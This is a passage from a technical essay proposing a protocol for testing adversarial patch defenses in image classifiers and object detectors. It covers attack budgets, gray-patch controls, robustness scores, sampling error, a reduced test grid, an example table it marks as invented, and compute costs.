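2. On 200 of the images, double the steps, then double the number of random starting patterns at the same positions. Continue until neither lowers accuracy by more than two points, and use the resulting budget for all images.
3. In five cells, including the reference cell and the held-out cell with the highest accuracy, try ten times as many steps on the 200 images. If accuracy drops by more than five points, raise the budget everywhere.
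4. On the images that survive, run an attack with a different loss, an attack without gradients, and the ready-made patches.

Under the searched rule, the ten positions are the starting points of ten searches.

The third step is included because doubling alone can stop too early. For one of Rao and colleagues' classifiers, it would have stopped at 100 steps, but the classifier's error more than tripled between 100 and 1,000 steps.

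More iterations don't help if the attack follows the wrong signal, so the fourth step changes the attack method. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, a standard gradient attack left a network called DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy, and a combination of two attacks from AutoAttack reduced this to zero. An earlier warning sign was that letting the standard attack change each pixel four times as much had lowered accuracy only from 16.7% to 14.4%.

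An attack without gradients can reveal the same problem. RobustBench displays a warning when its gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. For one model, the developers had reported 52.4% accuracy and AutoAttack found 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran the gradient-free attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. But random search generally can't replace gradients. In one of Kaufmann and colleagues' comparisons, 1,000 random tries per image only lowered accuracy to 74.1%, while the gradient search lowered it to 7.2%.

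A standard test would also check whether measured accuracy rises with patch size, which needs no additional attack. If patches are made for each image and the search covers every position, a larger square can do at least as much harm as a smaller one, because an attacker with a 96×96 patch can copy a harmful 64×64 patch into it and fill the rest with the image's own pixels. A rise in accuracy therefore means the attack with the larger patch was too weak. This doesn't hold if a position rule forbids the larger squares that would contain the smaller ones, as Rao and colleagues' ban on the image center did.

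Running an attack for more steps doesn't make it adaptive. *MRCert* (2026), which proposes a certified defense, describes an attack with 80 random starts of 150 steps each, or 12,000 steps per image. The attack has full access to the underlying classifier but no information about the step that recovers the correct label, so it is a strong test of the classifier but only an indirect test of the defense.

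### Gray patches and hidden objects

In every cell, the tester repeats the test with plain gray patches at the same positions the attack used. If the attack tries ten positions per image, the tester tries the gray patch at the same ten. With fewer positions, the gray patch would be less likely to cover something important, and the difference in results would look like an effect of the adversarial pattern.

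A gray patch can hide so much of an object that its label no longer makes sense. Rao and colleagues kept patches out of the image center, but this also excludes many patches that leave the object recognizable. A more precise rule would limit the share of the object's bounding box that a patch may cover.

Human raters can set that limit. Kaufmann and colleagues showed each attacked image to four raters, who chose a label or marked the image as too corrupted. By majority vote, the raters correctly labelled 95.4% of clean images and an average of 91.2% of attacked ones. For images attacked with a method called Glitch, they labelled only 80.2% correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous.

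For patches, raters would label images in which gray patches cover increasing shares of the object. The limit is the largest share at which their accuracy stays within five points of their accuracy on clean images. By that rule, Glitch would be too strong at the tested level. At the study's rate of $0.05 per label, having four raters label 200 images costs $40 for each combination of size and shape, or $480 for all 12. The organizers pay this once, since the gray images don't depend on the defense.

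Every cell should use the same images. If a tester drops images with small objects from the 96-pixel cells only, the remaining images may be easier, which would make the defense seem to handle large patches better than it does. An image therefore stays in the test only if it has at least ten permitted positions in every cell.

### Scores

The main scores for a cell g are A(g), the average robust accuracy over the tested positions, and W(g), the worst case for each image. These are R_avg and R_worst from the first section, except that an image counts as correct at a position only if it survives every attack there. O(g) is calculated like A(g), but with gray patches. If s is the reference cell, the seen-to-held-out gap for cell g is

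gap(g) = [O(g) − A(g)] − [O(s) − A(s)].

Each bracket is the loss caused by the adversarial pattern alone. A positive gap means the pattern does more harm in the held-out cell than in the seen one.

The test should report O alongside the gap. If a defense ruins every image with a gray patch, the attack can do no further damage, so the gap would look excellent. The undefended model's scores in the same cells also help, because they show whether the attack itself gets stronger there.

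The results should list all these scores for every cell and identify the worst cell by A and the worst by W. An average over the grid isn't useful, since anyone can raise it by adding easy cells.

### Sampling error

With N images and a measured accuracy A, the 95% margin is about

±1.96 √(A(1 − A)/N).

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is ±3.1 points for 1,000 images, ±4.4 for the 500 that *MRCert* attacks, and ±1.4 for 5,000. This margin accounts only for the choice of images. Training the same defense again could change the result by more, so developers should test at least two training runs in the reference cell and the worst cell.

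Using the same images in two cells gives a more precise estimate of the difference in accuracy between them. Suppose 10% of 1,000 images are classified correctly only in the first cell and 2% only in the second. The difference is eight points, with a margin of error of ±2.1 points. If the cells used separate sets of 1,000 images and had accuracies of 70% and 62%, the margin would be ±4.1 points.

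The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in the gap, which combines four accuracies, is to resample the images with replacement 1,000 times and recalculate the gap each time. Kimhi and colleagues describe the same method for PatchMap's averages.

The worst cell's score needs a correction because the tester picks that cell for its low score. If all 108 cells had a true accuracy of 50% and independent sampling errors, the lowest measured score would be about four points too low on average. Sharing images across cells reduces this bias, and retesting the worst cell on new images removes it.

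### From 108 cells to 53

The full grid has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 cells. With 1,000 images and 100 steps per image, it takes

108 × 1,000 × 100 = 10.8 million

image-gradient steps, each a forward and backward pass through the network for one image. This covers one position per image. Ten positions take 108 million steps, and searching for positions adds further forward passes.

A fractional design tests a balanced subset. Number the areas 0 to 3, starting with the reference area and ending with the largest, and number the levels of each other property 0 to 2, starting with the reference level. For every combination of area, shape and position rule, test only the number of patches given by

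number = (area + shape + position) mod 3,

where mod 3 means the remainder after division by 3. This leaves 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells. Every pair of levels from two different properties still occurs equally often. Each area appears three times with each shape, for example, and each shape four times with each number.

Two of the 36 cells are also among the ten that change one property at a time, so the two sets together have 44 cells. The tester then takes the worst of these and changes each of its properties in turn, which adds at most 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 cells. The total is at most 53 cells, or 53 million steps with ten positions, about half as many as the full grid requires.

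The balanced subset leaves out two thirds of the grid, so it can miss a failure that occurs in only one combination. It works best when failures extend over neighboring cells, as they would if a defense failed above a certain patch size regardless of shape. A developer who claims robustness over the whole grid should run all 108 combinations.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They are for eight cells for the defense above, with ten positions per image. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points. The reference is the 64×64 square.

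| Patches | Status | Gray, average (O) | Attack, average (A) | Gap | Gray, all ten positions | Attack, all ten positions (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 64×64 square | seen | 74 | 68 | 0 | 69 | 58 |
| One 32×32 square | seen | 77 | 73 | −2 | 75 | 66 |
| One 48×48 square | size, between | 76 | 70 | 0 | 73 | 61 |
| One 96×96 square | size, beyond | 62 | 31 | 25 | 49 | 12 |
| One 128×32 rectangle | shape | 73 | 60 | 7 | 67 | 46 |
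| One 64×64 square near the border | position | 77 | 69 | 2 | 75 | 37 |
| Four 32×32 squares | number | 70 | 63 | 1 | 63 | 50 |
| Four 96×24 rectangles near the border | size, shape, position and number | 66 | 22 | 38 | 56 | 5 |

The defense works on the patch size between its two training sizes but fails beyond them. Accuracy under attack is 37 points lower with the 96×96 square than with the reference. Gray patches account for 12 of those points, leaving 25.

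Four patches lower accuracy by five points, but the gray patches lower it by four, so there is hardly any evidence that the number of patches itself weakens the defense. The rectangle's seven-point gap is less clear-cut. The margin of error would be about ±6 points if the errors in the four accuracies were unrelated, but it should be smaller because the accuracies are measured on the same images.

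The average near the border (69%) is about the same as in the reference cell (68%), but the share of images that survive all ten positions falls from 58% to 37%. Gray patches don't cause this drop, since 75% of images survive them at the same positions.

The mean of the eight attack averages is 57%, which doesn't describe any of the cells well. The last row has the worst results on both measures, but it changes everything at once, so the tester would need the nine neighboring cells to find out why.

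### Changes for object detectors

The grid works for object detectors if the tester measures patch area as a share of each object's bounding box and counts patches per object, since a photograph may contain one person or ten.

Hiding and appearing attacks need separate grids. For hiding attacks, the AP that Zheng and colleagues recommend can't give a worst case for each image, because it ranks the boxes from all images together. The tester can add a simpler score, the share of objects that the detector still finds at all ten positions. This score requires a fixed confidence threshold, which the tester sets on clean images so that a defense can't gain by reporting every doubtful box.

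For appearing attacks, the tester places patches where there is no object, so the coverage limit does not apply. The tester counts false boxes of the target class, then uses the gray patches to measure how many appear without an adversarial pattern.

When a patch covers more of an object than the limit allows, the evaluator should ignore that object, counting it neither as found nor as missed. Objects in the same photograph aren't independent, so resampling should draw whole photographs. REAP's rendering could place patches more realistically on signs and other flat objects.

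Tests on detectors usually need a single patch that works on many images, which takes longer to optimize. Lee and colleagues' faster method takes 4.5 hours per patch, so making one patch for each of 44 cells would take about eight days on one graphics card.

### Cost, secrecy and realism

The most practical objection is the amount of compute the test needs. The 53 cells take 53 million steps, and the checks for longer attacks add about 50 million at the starting budget. ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million images, so 90 passes, the number that Kang and colleagues used on a 100-class subset, take 115 million steps. The test therefore needs roughly as much compute as training one ordinary ImageNet classifier. If the attacks need 1,000 steps per position, the 53 cells alone take 530 million steps. That is still less than half of what adversarial training with ten attack steps per image needs,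 which is about 1.3 billion steps for the same 90 passes.

Slow defenses are harder to test. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, so a single run on 1,000 images in each of ten cells takes three and a half days, and an attack with 1,000 steps per image would take more than nine years. The tester would have to attack a faster approximation and check the finished patches on the real defense. A laboratory with little computing time can limit the test to the ten cells that change one property. This leaves out combinations of changes but keeps the comparison between sizes, which matters more than adding images to a single cell.

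A second objection is that once a held-out set is public, developers can train on it. This is a serious problem for ready-made patches. It is less serious for a grid, where each test creates new patterns and only the masks are known in advance. Developers may train on those masks too, but must then declare the corresponding cells as seen.

The declaration depends on honesty, so the organizers should add some randomly chosen cells after the developer has frozen the defense. For example, they could draw a width between 70 and 110 pixels and a width-to-height ratio between 1 and 8. A defense that does well on the public grid but poorly on the random cells was probably tuned to the grid. Organizers should publish each draw after use and limit how often a developer can submit, because repeated scores reveal information about the random cells.

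The third objection is that the worst cases are unrealistic. Few attackers know every detail of a defense, and a person with a printed sticker can't try ten positions on each photograph. This is a fair reason to give A as much prominence as W. But an attacker who copies the model can search for a weak position beforehand and print the patch only once.

A developer who wants to exclude cells that can't occur in practice should list them before the test, because excluding them after seeing the scores would turn the held-out test into another round of tuning.
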